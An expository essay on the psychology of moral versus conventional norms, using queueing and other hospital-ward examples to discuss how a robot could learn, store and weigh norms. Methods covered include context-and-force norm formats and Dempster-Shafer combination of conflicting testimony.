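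For a robot whose supervisor waives a rule, the most important result is how often an authority's approval reversed people's judgments. People still judged the acts bad in 86% to 98% of responses, depending on which of the seven societies they came from. This is good evidence that adults would not let a supervisor authorise pushing patients out of the way. It is weaker evidence about harm that serves a purpose, such as holding down a confused patient for an injection. In the first of three studies in *Authority dependence and judgments of utilitarian harm* (Piazza, Sousa and Holbrook, 2013), participants' judgments of physical abuse during an interrogation that might prevent terrorist attacks did depend on what the military authority had ruled.

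### Disgust, perceived harm and reflection

If people sometimes give moral answers about acts that look harmless, something other than harm may be producing those answers. The philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed that it is emotion. *Norms with feeling* (2002) tested his theory that people learn all their rules from others but treat a rule as more than conventional when breaking it arouses a strong feeling. The theory explains why people treat rules against harm this way, since suffering upsets them, and it predicts that they will treat rules against disgusting acts the same way.

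Nichols asked participants about Bill, who spits into his glass of water at a dinner party and then drinks it. Participants tended to say that this would not be all right even if the hosts had said that anyone could spit in their food or drink, and they explained that spitting is disgusting. They tended to answer the same way about hitting. In a second experiment, Nichols also used a questionnaire to measure how easily participants were disgusted. The more easily disgusted participants rated the spitting as more serious and were less likely to accept it even with the hosts' permission.

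Nichols hadn't asked whether anyone at the table suffered. Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron (2009) repeated the experiment with that question added, and 71% of their participants said that Bill's spitting negatively affected the other guests. These participants were also more likely to say that it would be wrong even with the hosts' permission. When they gave the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the story instead of alongside it, the scores no longer predicted whether people thought spitting would be wrong under other social rules, but perceived harm did. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) report that perceived harm was also the best predictor for sibling incest, another supposedly harmless act.

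Kelly and colleagues give another reason to doubt Nichols. In their survey, 74% of participants accepted the custom of eating parts of dead relatives at funerals when foreign cultures practiced it, but only 56% accepted it from a group in Northern California. If disgust made people apply a rule everywhere, the two figures should have been about the same. However, Kelly and colleagues assumed the story would disgust people and did not measure whether it did.

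On balance, perceived harm explains the spitting results better than disgust. But the correlation can't show whether participants perceive harm before or after they judge spitting to be wrong. Someone who already feels sure that it is wrong may then look for a victim, which is roughly how Haidt thinks moral reasoning usually works. It would therefore be risky for a designer to treat strong feelings as a sign that a norm is moral, an idea found in the proposals for training robots discussed below.

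Some acts, like keeping left in the keep-right corridor, do harm only because of the rules in force. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) gives the example of driving on the left in the United States and contrasts it with torturing a puppy, which hurts the puppy whatever the community thinks. To see that driving on the left is merely unconventional, a person has to imagine a country where everyone does it and set aside what she knows about her own.

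Royzman and colleagues suspected that some people do this more readily than others. They surveyed about 700 American adults and measured how reflective they were with three maths puzzles, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. More reflective participants tended to call an act wrong regardless of social rules only if it was harmful in itself, like theft or fraud. Less reflective participants were more likely to also call wearing pyjamas to work or sexual intimacy between consenting adult siblings wrong regardless of social rules. Politics, education, age and the other traits they measured did not fully account for the difference.

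They also suggested that this could explain Haidt's findings about social class, because other research has linked poverty to worse cognitive performance. The encyclopedia rightly urges caution, since they didn't test the idea directly by comparing richer and poorer participants. Their main finding has a more practical use in interviews. A nurse asked whether it would be wrong to keep left in the corridor at another hospital may picture beds colliding and say yes. An interviewer can prevent this by explaining that everyone at that hospital has kept left for years.

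### The natural-kind defence

All these disputes raise the underlying question of whether Turiel's test identifies moral judgements. Philosophers have never agreed on what defines morality, so it is unclear why giving the "moral" pattern of answers should count as making a moral judgement.

Kelly and colleagues sketched one possible answer, which the philosopher Victor Kumar later developed. It treats moral judgement as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature and whose defining features scientists have to discover, as they did with gold. A chemist starts with samples that everyone agrees are gold and looks for properties that they share and other metals lack. If those properties regularly occur together, and something in nature links them, she can conclude that they are what makes something gold and use them to classify a doubtful nugget. Similarly, a psychologist can start with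 judgements that everyone would call moral, such as that unprovoked hitting is wrong. If people who make these judgements regularly regard the wrongness as general and independent of authority, while people who condemn wearing pyjamas to school regard that wrongness as neither, the two features may be what makes a judgement moral.

The defence works only if the features occur together, and in schoolyard cases they usually do. Researchers have found the same two patterns in toddlers and adults, in several nationalities and religions, and in autistic children. But there are exceptions. Orthodox Jewish children told Larry Nucci and Turiel that no authority could cancel certain religious rules, yet did not apply the rules to everyone. The college students Nichols tested gave the same mixed answers about disgusting table manners. Kumar replies that a natural kind can have exceptions, so the issue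 is how many there are. Stephen Stich, one of Kelly's co-authors, thinks the studies of adult cases found enough to cast serious doubt on the defence.

Even the schoolyard results may partly reflect how bad each act seemed to the children. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional misdeeds that children considered equally serious. The children did not distinguish between them in their answers about rules or in their reasons. That interpretation fits poorly, though, with the finding by Ball and colleagues that children's seriousness ratings vary separately from their answers about authority and rules.

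Evidence from psychopaths once seemed to support the distinction between moral and conventional norms. James Blair (1995) reported that psychopathic offenders gave similar answers about moral and conventional transgressions, which suggested that they lacked a specific ability other people have. But his study included only ten psychopaths. When Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tested 109 offenders with a modified task, psychopathy scores did not predict performance.

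Researchers have hardly studied most of the things that people around the world condemn, so nobody can yet count the exceptions. Blasphemy, speaking ill of the dead, marrying a cousin and failing to circumcise one's sons are all serious transgressions somewhere, and nobody knows which pattern of answers people would give about them. Some philosophers no longer expect a clean result. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, argues that moral judgement is probably not a distinctive kind of judgement, in which case no test could pick it out. *Representations of moral violations* gives more reason for optimism. It reports that people largely agree on the features of moral violations but differ predictably over which acts count. If so, a designer could use the same set of questions for everyone but could not rely on a single list of moral norms.

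### Moral rules as a kind of social norm

Joseph Heath (2017) thinks philosophers welcomed Turiel's results too eagerly. Many of them fear that if moral rules are just one kind of social norm and have much in common with etiquette, then right and wrong will vary from place to place as table manners do. Turiel seemed to offer scientific proof that moral rules are entirely different from social norms.

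His experiments show only that people treat some rules differently from others, which they could do even if all the rules were social norms. Breaking a convention can also hurt someone. If staff on a ward greet everyone except one visitor, she may reasonably feel slighted, because she is worse off than the custom gave her reason to expect. The custom also lets onlookers see that the silence was an insult. Once the supervisor announces that staff will no longer greet visitors, visitors have no reason to expect a greeting and are not injured by its absence.

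On this view, greeting and pushing differ in how much of the harm depends on what people expect. Almost all of the visitor's injury depends on expectations, while almost none of the harm of a bruise does. This is close to Royzman and colleagues' distinction between harms that depend on the rules and harms that don't, and it allows for cases in between, which the Grounds View does not. A designer need not settle this dispute, because both views imply that the supervisor can cancel the requirement to greet but not the harm of a bruise. The views differ on norms such as taking turns, where an established practice gives people claims against each other.

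### What a designer can assume

Designers can safely rely on psychologists' distinction between moral and conventional norms in the clearest cases. Adults in very different societies still condemn unprovoked and unjust harm when an authority approves of it, so a robot should not shove a patient even if an authority permits it. People usually accept breaches of dress codes and greeting customs when an authority permits them, at least in the Western groups that researchers have studied most.

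Many of the norms that cause arguments on a hospital ward fall between the clearly moral and the clearly conventional. Staff may disagree about when they may restrain a patient, how they should handle a dead body, or whether a religious dietary rule binds someone who can't speak for himself. Asking whether such a norm depends on authority may give a conflicting result to asking whether it applies everywhere, and the answers may vary with class, religion or how hard the person thought about the question. A robot that has to put each of these norms into one of two categories will be more certain than it should be. It would do better to record that people disagree and ask someone before acting.

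The robot also needs information about what people believe the consequences to be. Suppose a ward bans flowers at the bedside. One nurse thinks the vase water spreads infection, so she says the supervisor must not lift the ban. Another thinks flowers are merely untidy and would let the supervisor decide. Both nurses could hold the same moral principles. If tests showed that the water was harmless, the first nurse would probably change her answer, but a robot that had stored her rule as moral without her reason would keep refusing the flowers.

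## Queueing: a convention that carries a moral claim

The rule about waiting one's turn at the medicine counter falls between the clearly moral and the clearly conventional. It is easier to classify once a designer notices that it combines several rules, some of which a hospital could change without wronging anyone.

### The arbitrary part and the rest

People can stand in a line along the left wall or the right, take numbered tickets, or sit and listen for their names. None of these arrangements is correct in itself, and in some places people use none of them. In *The Rules We Live By*, the psychologist Kristen Dunfield (2025) recalls gasping on a German platform when the passengers all rushed the train at once instead of boarding in order of arrival.

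Serving people in order of arrival is less arbitrary than the shape of the line, but there are alternatives. Emergency departments treat the sickest patients first. In preliminary results from an SRCD conference on child development, 62% of the children asked preferred an egalitarian procedure to order of arrival.

Losing one's turn, on the other hand, means a longer wait whatever the local customs are. Suppose five people are in line when a robot arrives, and each of them, like the robot, takes three minutes to serve. If the robot joins the back of the line, it waits 15 minutes. If it goes to the front, it doesn't wait, but each of the five people waits three minutes longer, which adds up to the same 15 minutes. The robot has only moved its own wait onto people who did not agree to it.

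If the robot needs 30 seconds, the five people lose two and a half minutes in total, while the robot still saves 15 minutes. In general, if *n* people are waiting, each needs *s* minutes of service and the robot needs *t* minutes, cutting in reduces the total wait by *n*(*s* − *t*) minutes. This may be one reason people are more relaxed about quick requests.

Larry Nucci divides the rule in much the same way in *Social Domain Theory*, an overview of Turiel's approach. He considers lining up for cinema tickets largely a convention. But where people use lines to take turns, he argues, cutting in also violates their rules for maintaining fairness.

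Queueing involves procedural fairness, which concerns the rules for deciding who gets something. *The effect of waiting on aggressive tendencies toward emergency department staff* argues that this is the most relevant kind of fairness for queues, because everyone wants the same service and staff can provide it to only one or a few people at a time. People generally consider first come, first served fair, and they often see departures from it as unfair.

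### Putting each part through the probes

An interviewer could ask the nurses whether the supervisor may replace the line with tickets (the authority probe) and whether another hospital may call out names instead (the generality probe). The nurses would presumably say yes to both, so the form of the queue would count as a convention.

The authority probe gives a less clear result for jumping a queue. The nurses would probably accept it if the supervisor sent the robot to the front because a patient upstairs needed a drug at once, but not if she was doing a friend a favour. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* uses a questionnaire on moral judgement in which one item illustrates unfairness with a boy who skips to the front of the line because his friend is an employee. The friend presumably let him in, and the favour makes it worse. Permission from staff therefore doesn't settle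 whether cutting in is fair, because their reason for giving it also matters.

The generality probe can mislead in a different way. If the interviewer asks whether people may go ahead of earlier arrivals in a place where nobody queues, most would probably say yes, and she might conclude that the whole rule is a convention. But nobody on Dunfield's platform had a turn to lose, because there was no queue. She should also ask about another hospital where people do queue, and the answer is likely to be no. The first question changes the practice to test whether the arrangement could have been different, while the second keeps it to test whether people have a claim against each other once the arrangement exists.

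It is less certain that people see this claim as moral in the way they see the rule against pushing. In research by Yucel and colleagues, adults and older children rated unfairness as less serious than other moral violations but more serious than breaches of convention. Deutchman and Yang (2026), in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, asked 535 Americans about harm, fairness, convention, generosity or purity. Their participants also placed unfair acts in the middle, rating them on a 100-point scale as about five points more important to avoid than unconventional acts and about five points less important to avoid than harmful ones.

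Participants' reasons for behaving fairly looked less moral. They were more likely to say that they behaved fairly because others expected it, and less likely to say that they wanted to, than when explaining conventional or harm-related behaviour. Deutchman and Yang conclude that fairness may be better classified as a social norm, but they asked about motives, not authority. Someone may queue only because everyone else does and still think that anyone who pushes in has wronged her, so the result is compatible with a real moral claim that depends on a shared practice.

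### Greeting visitors and driving on the right

"Could the supervisor change this rule?" can mean either "Could she change it for everyone?" or "Could she exempt one robot while everyone else still follows it?" Asking both questions distinguishes queueing from two other rules that are also partly conventional.

| Rule | Could she change it for everyone? | Could she exempt one robot? |
|---|---|---|
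| Greeting visitors | Yes | Yes, if visitors know |
| Keeping right in the corridor | Yes, with notice | No, because beds could collide |
| Waiting one's turn | Yes, with notice and credit for time already waited | Only for a reason that the people waiting could accept |

Heath's account of greeting implies that silence offends visitors only if they expect a greeting, so a robot known never to greet anyone does them no wrong. Forms of address also depend on a shared meaning. Nucci points out that only an agreed rule makes "professor" better or worse than "Mr" or a first name. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, young children accept that schools may use different forms of address and that school leaders may choose them.

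Driving on the wrong side of the road can kill someone even if it insults nobody. Dunfield calls such rules multifaceted because both conventional and moral concerns bear on them. The choice of side is arbitrary, as Sweden showed when it moved all its traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967. But no official could have made it safe for one motorist to keep driving on the left the next morning. As in the ward's corridor, the convention carries moral weight because breaking it risks a collision.

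Queueing resembles driving in that people rely on each other to follow the convention. The stakes are usually lower, but pushing into a queue always makes someone wait longer, while driving on the wrong side only risks a crash. The people in a queue can also consent to the loss. If everyone waiting at the medicine counter waves the robot forward, it wrongs nobody by going first. But if an oncoming porter waves a robot onto the wrong side of a corridor, his consent doesn't make it safe for the patient coming round the corner behind him.

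### When people accept cutting in

Some exceptions to the queueing rule are so familiar that people hardly notice them. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer in a deli who has bought soup, drops his spoon, and asks for another without queueing again. He could probably also ask for tap water, but probably not for a soda, even if the soda took no longer to serve. The time a request takes can't by itself explain which exceptions people allow.

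The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. They assigned each person to one of three settings: a deli with 12 scenarios, a bathroom with seven, or airport security with six. In each scenario, someone had a different reason for wanting to skip the line. In the deli, one person was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, another had come to repair the oven, and a third wanted a sandwich. At the airport, one traveller's flight left in 20 minutes and another's in three hours.

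Participants judged whether cutting in was acceptable, yes or no. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off it would leave the first, middle and last person in line, everyone in line combined, and the person cutting in. Other questions covered how people would fare if everyone in the same situation cut in, and how likely the scenario was. Half made the ratings before the judgements and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference to the judgements in any of the 25 scenarios.

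The share of people who accepted a request to skip the line varied by degrees from one scenario to the next, a pattern that neither of two simple rules would produce. If people had simply applied the rule "don't cut in line", they would have rejected nearly every request. If they had applied the slightly better rule that a person may skip the line unless they want the main service it provides, they would have accepted some requests almost unanimously and rejected the others.

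The answer to "what if everyone in this situation did it?" correlated with permission more strongly than any other rating. Psychologists call this reasoning universalisation. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes an experiment that isolates it, in which someone considers using a new fishing hook. A few people could use the hook without harm, but if too many did, the fish population would collapse. Both adults and children made judgements in such cases that fitted universalisation. At the deli, everyone who drops a spoon could ask for another without disrupting the line, but if everyone who wanted a soda went to the front, there would be no line left.

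The correlation doesn't establish that universalising caused the judgements, since people who already disapproved of a request may have predicted worse consequences. The study also can't establish that location itself matters. Participants judged airport requests differently from those in the deli and bathroom, but the reasons for cutting in also differed between the settings.

The benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect on whether cutting in was permitted. However, the question about benefit may have failed to measure urgency, because ratings did not reliably depend on the reason for cutting in, even though the reasons ranged from hunger for a sandwich to a diabetic's need for sugar. A designer who took the result at face value might build a robot that ignored need, which would be a mistake in a hospital.

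### A model of the exceptions

Awad and colleagues wanted a machine to represent these judgements, so they started with conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, a format for preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring red wine to white with meat. A standard CP-net has no separate place for the facts of a situation or for estimates of the consequences, so they added both and called the result a SEP-net, for scenario, evaluation and preference.

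Suppose the ward robot has to return a mislabelled bottle to the medicine counter. A SEP-net would handle the request in three steps:

1. The scenario variables record the facts, here the location (medicine counter) and the reason (mislabelled bottle).
2. The evaluation variables hold estimates based on those facts. The robot might estimate the effect on the first person in line at −3, and the effect if everyone with a mislabelled bottle did the same at −2.
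3. The preference variable gives the verdict, which the robot looks up in a table of what people preferred when the estimates were similar.

A scenario variable can also determine the verdict directly, without any estimates. The researchers give the example of a man who never lets anyone cut in at an airport, for security reasons, but elsewhere decides based on whether he is running late. They intend the direct route to represent quick rule-following and the route through estimates to represent deliberation.

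In a later summary with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the model with standard machine-learning methods. The better version correctly predicted 78.7% of people's answers on data it had not trained on. It matched XGBoost, a widely used general-purpose method, and did better than a random forest (76.5%) or a support vector machine (71.2%). Its main advantage over XGBoost is that a designer can see which estimates led to a verdict. But the network built from the survey lists 25 reasons for cutting in, and a mislabelled bottle isn't one of them, so a designer would have to find the estimates for it some other way.

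One way to decide whether someone may skip the line is to compute the consequences. *When it's not out of line to get out of line* uses a virtual world in which figures queue for water, and simulates what would happen if they all left the line and went straight to the water. Another way is to imagine a negotiation. Levine and colleagues (2024) propose that people decide whether they may break a rule by working out what the parties would agree to if they could discuss it, which they call virtual bargaining. People waiting for medicine would probably agree to let someone return a dangerous bottle without waiting, since any of them might need to do the same one day.

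### Whether people hold robots to the same rule

Everyone who cut in line in these scenarios was human, and people might judge a robot differently. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives* (Xiao Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) provides some indirect evidence from children at a kindergarten in Changsha, China.

The first study involved 36 children with an average age of 5.7. An experimenter introduced them to humans and robots who followed or broke everyday rules about waiting in line, offering a seat and disposing of rubbish. The children then saw pictures of a vehicle heading towards some of these characters and chose whether to divert it towards others. They made 32 of these choices, rating how appropriate each one was on a seven-point scale of faces. The second study repeated the procedure with 38 other children, with an average age of 5.9, but used characters who had behaved morally or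 immorally. The immoral ones drove dangerously, hit people or threw objects at them.

In the first study, children diverted the vehicle in 99% of cases when this saved rule-followers instead of rule-breakers, and in 3% or fewer when it saved rule-breakers instead of rule-followers. Their ratings did not differ reliably between humans and robots. In the second study, children thought it more appropriate to save an immoral human than an immoral robot. When everyone in the picture was immoral, for example, the average ratings were 2.78 for humans and 2.28 for robots. They rated saving moral humans and saving moral robots similarly.

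The results fit the idea that children apply conventions equally to humans and robots but give humans priority when lives are at stake. However, when Zeng and colleagues compared the two studies directly, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and they call the contrast "suggestive rather than conclusive". In one analysis of each study, children also diverted the vehicle more often in human scenarios, but a second statistical model did not reproduce this.

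Another problem with treating the first study as a test of convention is that at least one of its "conventional" violations, cutting in line, is also unfair because it takes other people's time. The ratings concerned what to do with a runaway vehicle, and children might judge a robot that cut in line at a counter by other standards. A designer can't conclude much about adults on a ward, but she has no good reason to expect them to excuse a robot for cutting in.

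### What the robot could store

A robot that stored "wait in line: obligatory" would not know which instructions from staff to accept. It could instead store the parts separately:

| Part of the norm | Type | What staff may do |
|---|---|---|
| Line, tickets or names, and where to stand | Convention | Change it whenever they like |
| Order of service, such as by arrival or urgency | Convention limited by fairness | Change it for everyone, with notice and for a reason connected with the service |
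| Not taking the turn of someone who is waiting | Claim of fairness, wherever people take turns | Make justified exceptions, but not grant favours |

The robot also needs a list of justified exceptions. Urgent medical need should be one. Another is a quick request from someone who has already had their turn, like the customer who dropped his spoon. A third is consent from everyone who would have to wait longer, since the person at the front can't consent for those behind her.

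People's judgements about exceptions vary by degrees, so the robot should store how many of the people surveyed accepted each exception, not just a yes or no. It should also record whom each errand is for, because a delay might harm a patient waiting for medicine even though the robot itself loses nothing by standing in line.

If the robot's reason for going ahead isn't on the list, it could estimate what would happen if everyone in the same situation did so. If it is still unsure, it should join the back of the line, which usually delays it by only a few minutes. If a patient may need help sooner, it should call a nurse while it waits.

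## Learning every norm by the same method

Splitting the queueing rule into a convention and a claim of fairness requires someone to decide which part is which. Uniform norm learning, the simplest kind, avoids the need for that decision. The robot learns all its norms by one method and stores them in one format, without marking which are moral. It learns, stores and applies "don't hit people" and "don't slurp your soup" in the same way, though the two may differ in where they apply and how strongly people insist on them.

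A uniform learner goes through roughly these steps:

1. It collects evidence, such as an instruction from a nurse, a habit that staff share, or a complaint from a visitor.
2. It translates each piece of evidence into a behaviour, a context and a label such as "obligatory" or "impermissible".
3. It looks for a stored norm with the same behaviour and context. If there is one, it adds the new evidence there, and otherwise it opens a new entry.
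4. It combines the evidence in each entry to calculate how much support each label has.
5. When it enters a context, it looks up the norms for that context and follows the ones with enough support.

None of these steps uses people's reasons for holding a norm.

### Norms with a context and a strength

Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz, Vasanth Sarathy and their colleagues developed a detailed format for such norms. In their 2020 methodology for teaching robots, Malle and colleagues write a norm as five items:

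*N* = ⟨*S*, *C*, *A*, *D*<sub>f</sub>, *P*⟩

*S* is the community, *C* the context and *A* the action. *D*<sub>f</sub> is the deontic label together with its force, which is how strongly people demand the action of each other. It runs from −1 for the strictest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strictest requirements. *P* is the norm's prevalence, or how widely the community follows it. When the ward robot enters a patient's room, it needs only the norms for that context.

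People's own norms seem to depend on context in this way, at least when they prescribe actions. Malle and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of four everyday scenes and asked which of 14 actions one was supposed to do, or not allowed to do, in each. Earlier participants had listed half of the actions for that scene and half for other scenes. People recognised more than 90% of the prescriptions listed for the scene but accepted only about half of those from other scenes. The gap was much smaller for prohibitions.

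The robot settles conflicts between norms by comparing their force. Suppose the ward robot is late with clean linen and a visitor is blocking the corridor. Pushing past would break a prohibition with a force of, say, −0.95. Waiting would break the norm of being efficient, which Malle and colleagues treat as a mild requirement with a force of 0.3. Waiting is the smaller violation, so the robot waits. The robot is penalized for breaking norms but not rewarded for keeping them, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for not crashing into objects.

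Evidence of a norm can come from instructions, common behaviour and expressions of disapproval. Malle and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a robot could also use the consequences of what people do. On a hot day at the beach, many people queue for ice cream and many people eat it. Queueing takes time they would rather not give up, which suggests that they are following a norm, while eating the ice cream needs no such explanation. Malle and colleagues noted that no algorithm at the time could use this information, since a robot would have to work out what people wanted and what they had given up.

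Under the 2020 methodology, the robot would practice through a game in which it describes how it would carry out a task and people from the ward correct it. They might tell it that it has mistaken the context, missed a norm, or given a norm the wrong force.

The robot would still start with its prepared list of legal, moral and social norms, but these have the same format as the learned norms, and that format doesn't mark which norms are moral.

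### A robot that asks what it may do

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle also developed a version that shows how certain the robot is. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) write it as *N* = *D*<sub>C</sub><sup>[α, β]</sup> *A*, where the interval from α to β expresses the support for applying label *D* to action *A* in context *C*. Ayub and Wagner tried it on Pepper, a humanoid robot, which they drove through two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on the Penn State campus.

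In each place, Pepper filmed its surroundings, guessed what kind of room it was in, and had a person confirm or correct the guess. It was right 80% of the time, both for kinds of room it had seen before and for new ones, which it was supposed to report as unknown. It then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to perform actions picked at random from a set of six. Ayub and Wagner set this limit because they expected people to find more questions annoying.

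The table shows some of the permissions that Pepper learned. An interval of [1, 1] means certainly permitted, and [0, 0] means certainly not.

| Action | Bathroom | Library | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk loudly | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| Talk quietly | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| Watch (use its camera) | [0, 0] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |

Pepper stored the ban on using its camera in a bathroom exactly as it stored the ban on talking loudly in a library. The first protects people's privacy, which many would call a right, while the second is closer to etiquette. (Pepper had already filmed the bathroom in order to recognise it.)

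The experimenter typed all the answers, based on earlier studies of norms, so the experiment shows that the procedure runs on a real robot but not that it would work with real staff. Pepper also became completely certain after a single answer. When the experimenter said that Pepper could not talk quietly in the first library, the interval became [0, 0]. It widened to [0, 0.5] when the experimenter said that Pepper could talk quietly in the second.

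### Norm frames

Olson and Forbus built a system that learns from English sentences, some of which are normative testimony, or statements about what people should or should not do. The system stores each norm as a frame with four slots: behaviour, context (which can stay empty), evaluation and prevalence. "You should not steal" fills the evaluation slot of the frame for stealing with "impermissible", and "People sometimes steal" fills its prevalence slot with "sometimes".

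The wording determines the label. "Should", "must" and bare commands such as "Sit in church" count as evidence that an action is obligatory. "Should not" and "do not" count as evidence that it is impermissible. "You can" and "you may" count as evidence that it is optional, because a speaker who thought the action was required would normally have said so.

The researchers tested the system on 100 short sentences stating norms, half about what people should do and half about what they do. They wrote some themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and web pages about norms and morals. They also included 135 sentences that stated no norm, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The system found a norm in all 100 norm sentences and wrongly found one in 4 of the 135 others. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The sentences were simple and followed patterns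 the system was built to recognise, so the results mainly show that its method of storing and combining evidence works once it has understood a sentence.

### Combining testimony that conflicts

Olson and Forbus, like Sarathy and his colleagues, combine evidence using Dempster-Shafer theory. Ordinary probability theory would divide all of a robot's belief among the possible answers, here "obligatory", "optional" and "impermissible". Dempster-Shafer theory also lets the robot leave some belief unassigned, to represent what it doesn't know. Each share of belief, including the unassigned share, is called a mass, and the masses add up to 1.

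The robot can also assign a mass to a group of answers. Olson and Forbus imagine a child at a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor without anyone objecting. The behaviour might be required or merely allowed, so the child can give a mass to "obligatory or optional" without dividing it between the two.

For plain statements, their system gives 0.9 to the answer the speaker supports and leaves 0.1 unassigned, because it treats no speaker as fully reliable. If one person says that an act is impermissible and two others say that it is obligatory, the system gives 0.9 to "impermissible" for the first statement and 0.9 to "obligatory" for each of the other two.

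The robot can start by combining the two speakers who agree, multiplying every mass from one by every mass from the other. Their support for "obligatory" gives a product of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Unassigned mass is compatible with any answer, so multiplying each speaker's support by the other's unassigned mass adds another 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to "obligatory". The total for "obligatory" is 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.99, and the remaining 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 is still unassigned.

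Next, the robot combines this result with the speaker who disagrees:

| | Obligatory (0.99) | Unassigned (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **Impermissible (0.9)** | Conflict: 0.891 | Impermissible: 0.009 |
| **Unassigned (0.1)** | Obligatory: 0.099 | Unassigned: 0.001 |

An act can't be both obligatory and impermissible, so the product in the top left cell supports nothing. Dempster's rule, the standard method, discards this conflict, called *K*, and divides the other products by 1 − *K* so that they add up to 1 again. Here 1 − *K* is 0.109, which gives these masses:

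- Obligatory: 0.099 / 0.109 ≈ 0.908
- Impermissible: 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 0.083
- Unassigned: 0.001 / 0.109 ≈ 0.009

The robot's belief in "obligatory" is the mass that directly supports that label, 0.908. The label's plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it, 0.908 + 0.009 = 0.917. Olson and Forbus's system accepts a label when the midpoint between belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. The midpoint here is about 0.913, so the robot concludes that the act is obligatory.

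The calculation does not include the act itself, so the robot would arrive at the same 0.91 whether the three people were discussing slurping soup in a noodle shop or hitting people. In either case, it would conclude that it should perform the act.

The rule depends on the margin between the two sides, not on their proportions. With masses of 0.9, fifty-one speakers against fifty would give the majority's label a score of about 0.909, enough to pass the threshold. The rule also treats the speakers as independent, so two nurses who both repeat the ward handbook count as two sources.

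An even split can leave every label below the threshold. In another of Olson and Forbus's examples, two sources tell the robot that it can eat on the bus, two that it shouldn't, and one that it should. "Optional" and "impermissible" each end up with about 0.48, "obligatory" gets 0.04, and less than 0.01 remains unassigned. Because so little is unassigned, the robot can distinguish this disagreement from a lack of evidence, though a cautious designer could have it ask someone in either case.

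### The case for a single method

A hospital ward has too many norms for anyone to list, and they change. A robot that learns every norm by the same method can pick up one its designer never thought of, such as a rule that nobody sits in a particular chair because a long-term patient's wife always uses it. It also can't misclassify the rule, because it doesn't have to decide whether the rule is a moral norm, a convention or etiquette before learning it.

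Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading the Room* that norms vary so much between groups, and change so quickly, that AI models joining human groups can't rely on what they learned in training. The models must work out what a group allows from its reactions. A method that does this could learn any norm, whatever its content.

To test how close current models come, they had a language model join two others in answering difficult exam questions. The other two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they answered "No response." The researchers tried 48 such rules. Given only a record of the last ten discussions, the newcomer mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it was a leading model. It did much better with an added component that inferred the group's norm or edited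 messages to fit it, but success still varied widely by rule and model.

The models also copied habits unrelated to the rule. In one case the group required a certain symbol, and its members also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer concluded that all four were compulsory. The models kept copying such habits even when the researchers penalised it. The method may be able to learn any norm in principle, but these models could not reliably tell a norm from a common habit.

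People may themselves rely on general-purpose learning. In 2015, Malle and colleagues suggested that humans learn norms flexibly but represent them in one general logical format. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that children's early enforcement of norms needs no special mechanism. People and other animals like what is familiar and tend to find surprises unpleasant. Seeing someone behave unusually therefore makes an onlooker feel worse and become less friendly, which acts as a mild punishment. This could explain how enforcement starts, but it doesn't explain why three-year-olds let a puppet opt out of a conventional rule but not a moral one.

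A second argument is that a norm's force and context capture much of the difference between moral norms and conventions. A rule against pushing would apply in every context on the ward with a force near −1, while a rule to greet people would apply only at the entrance with a force of perhaps 0.4. The robot would then hardly ever push anyone and would skip a greeting in an emergency, which is what most people would want. This works only if people insist most strongly on the norms that matter most morally.

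If a robot learns every norm by the same method, its designer also doesn't have to write a list of moral norms that others may reject. People in Bhubaneswar and Chicago would write different lists, and so might the surgeons and cleaners on a hospital ward. But the designer still has to choose who teaches the robot. Malle and colleagues concede that some people will try to corrupt it, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and trust the rest of the community to correct the damage.

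### The theory of appropriateness

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind and several universities, have proposed a theory that would make it seem natural to learn every norm by the same method. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* models people as if each had a large language model in their brain. On this theory, people usually decide what to do by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. In effect, they ask themselves what a person like them does in a situation like this.

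The theory builds up to norms in three stages:

- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. To define this, Leibo and colleagues imagine editing someone's memories so that everyone who ever said "hello" had said "duck duck duck" instead. If the person would then greet people with "duck duck duck", the greeting was a convention for them. The more memories one edits, the likelier the new greeting becomes.
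- A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval, including gossip about someone who isn't there.
- A norm exists when sanctioning is itself a convention throughout society. Slurping soup breaks a norm if people generally disapprove of slurping because others do.

The same definition covers the norm against hitting, so moral norms are not a separate kind of norm. Leibo and colleagues say that people call a norm moral to claim that it should take precedence over others and apply very widely. Making this claim is itself a form of sanctioning, because it encourages listeners to comply.

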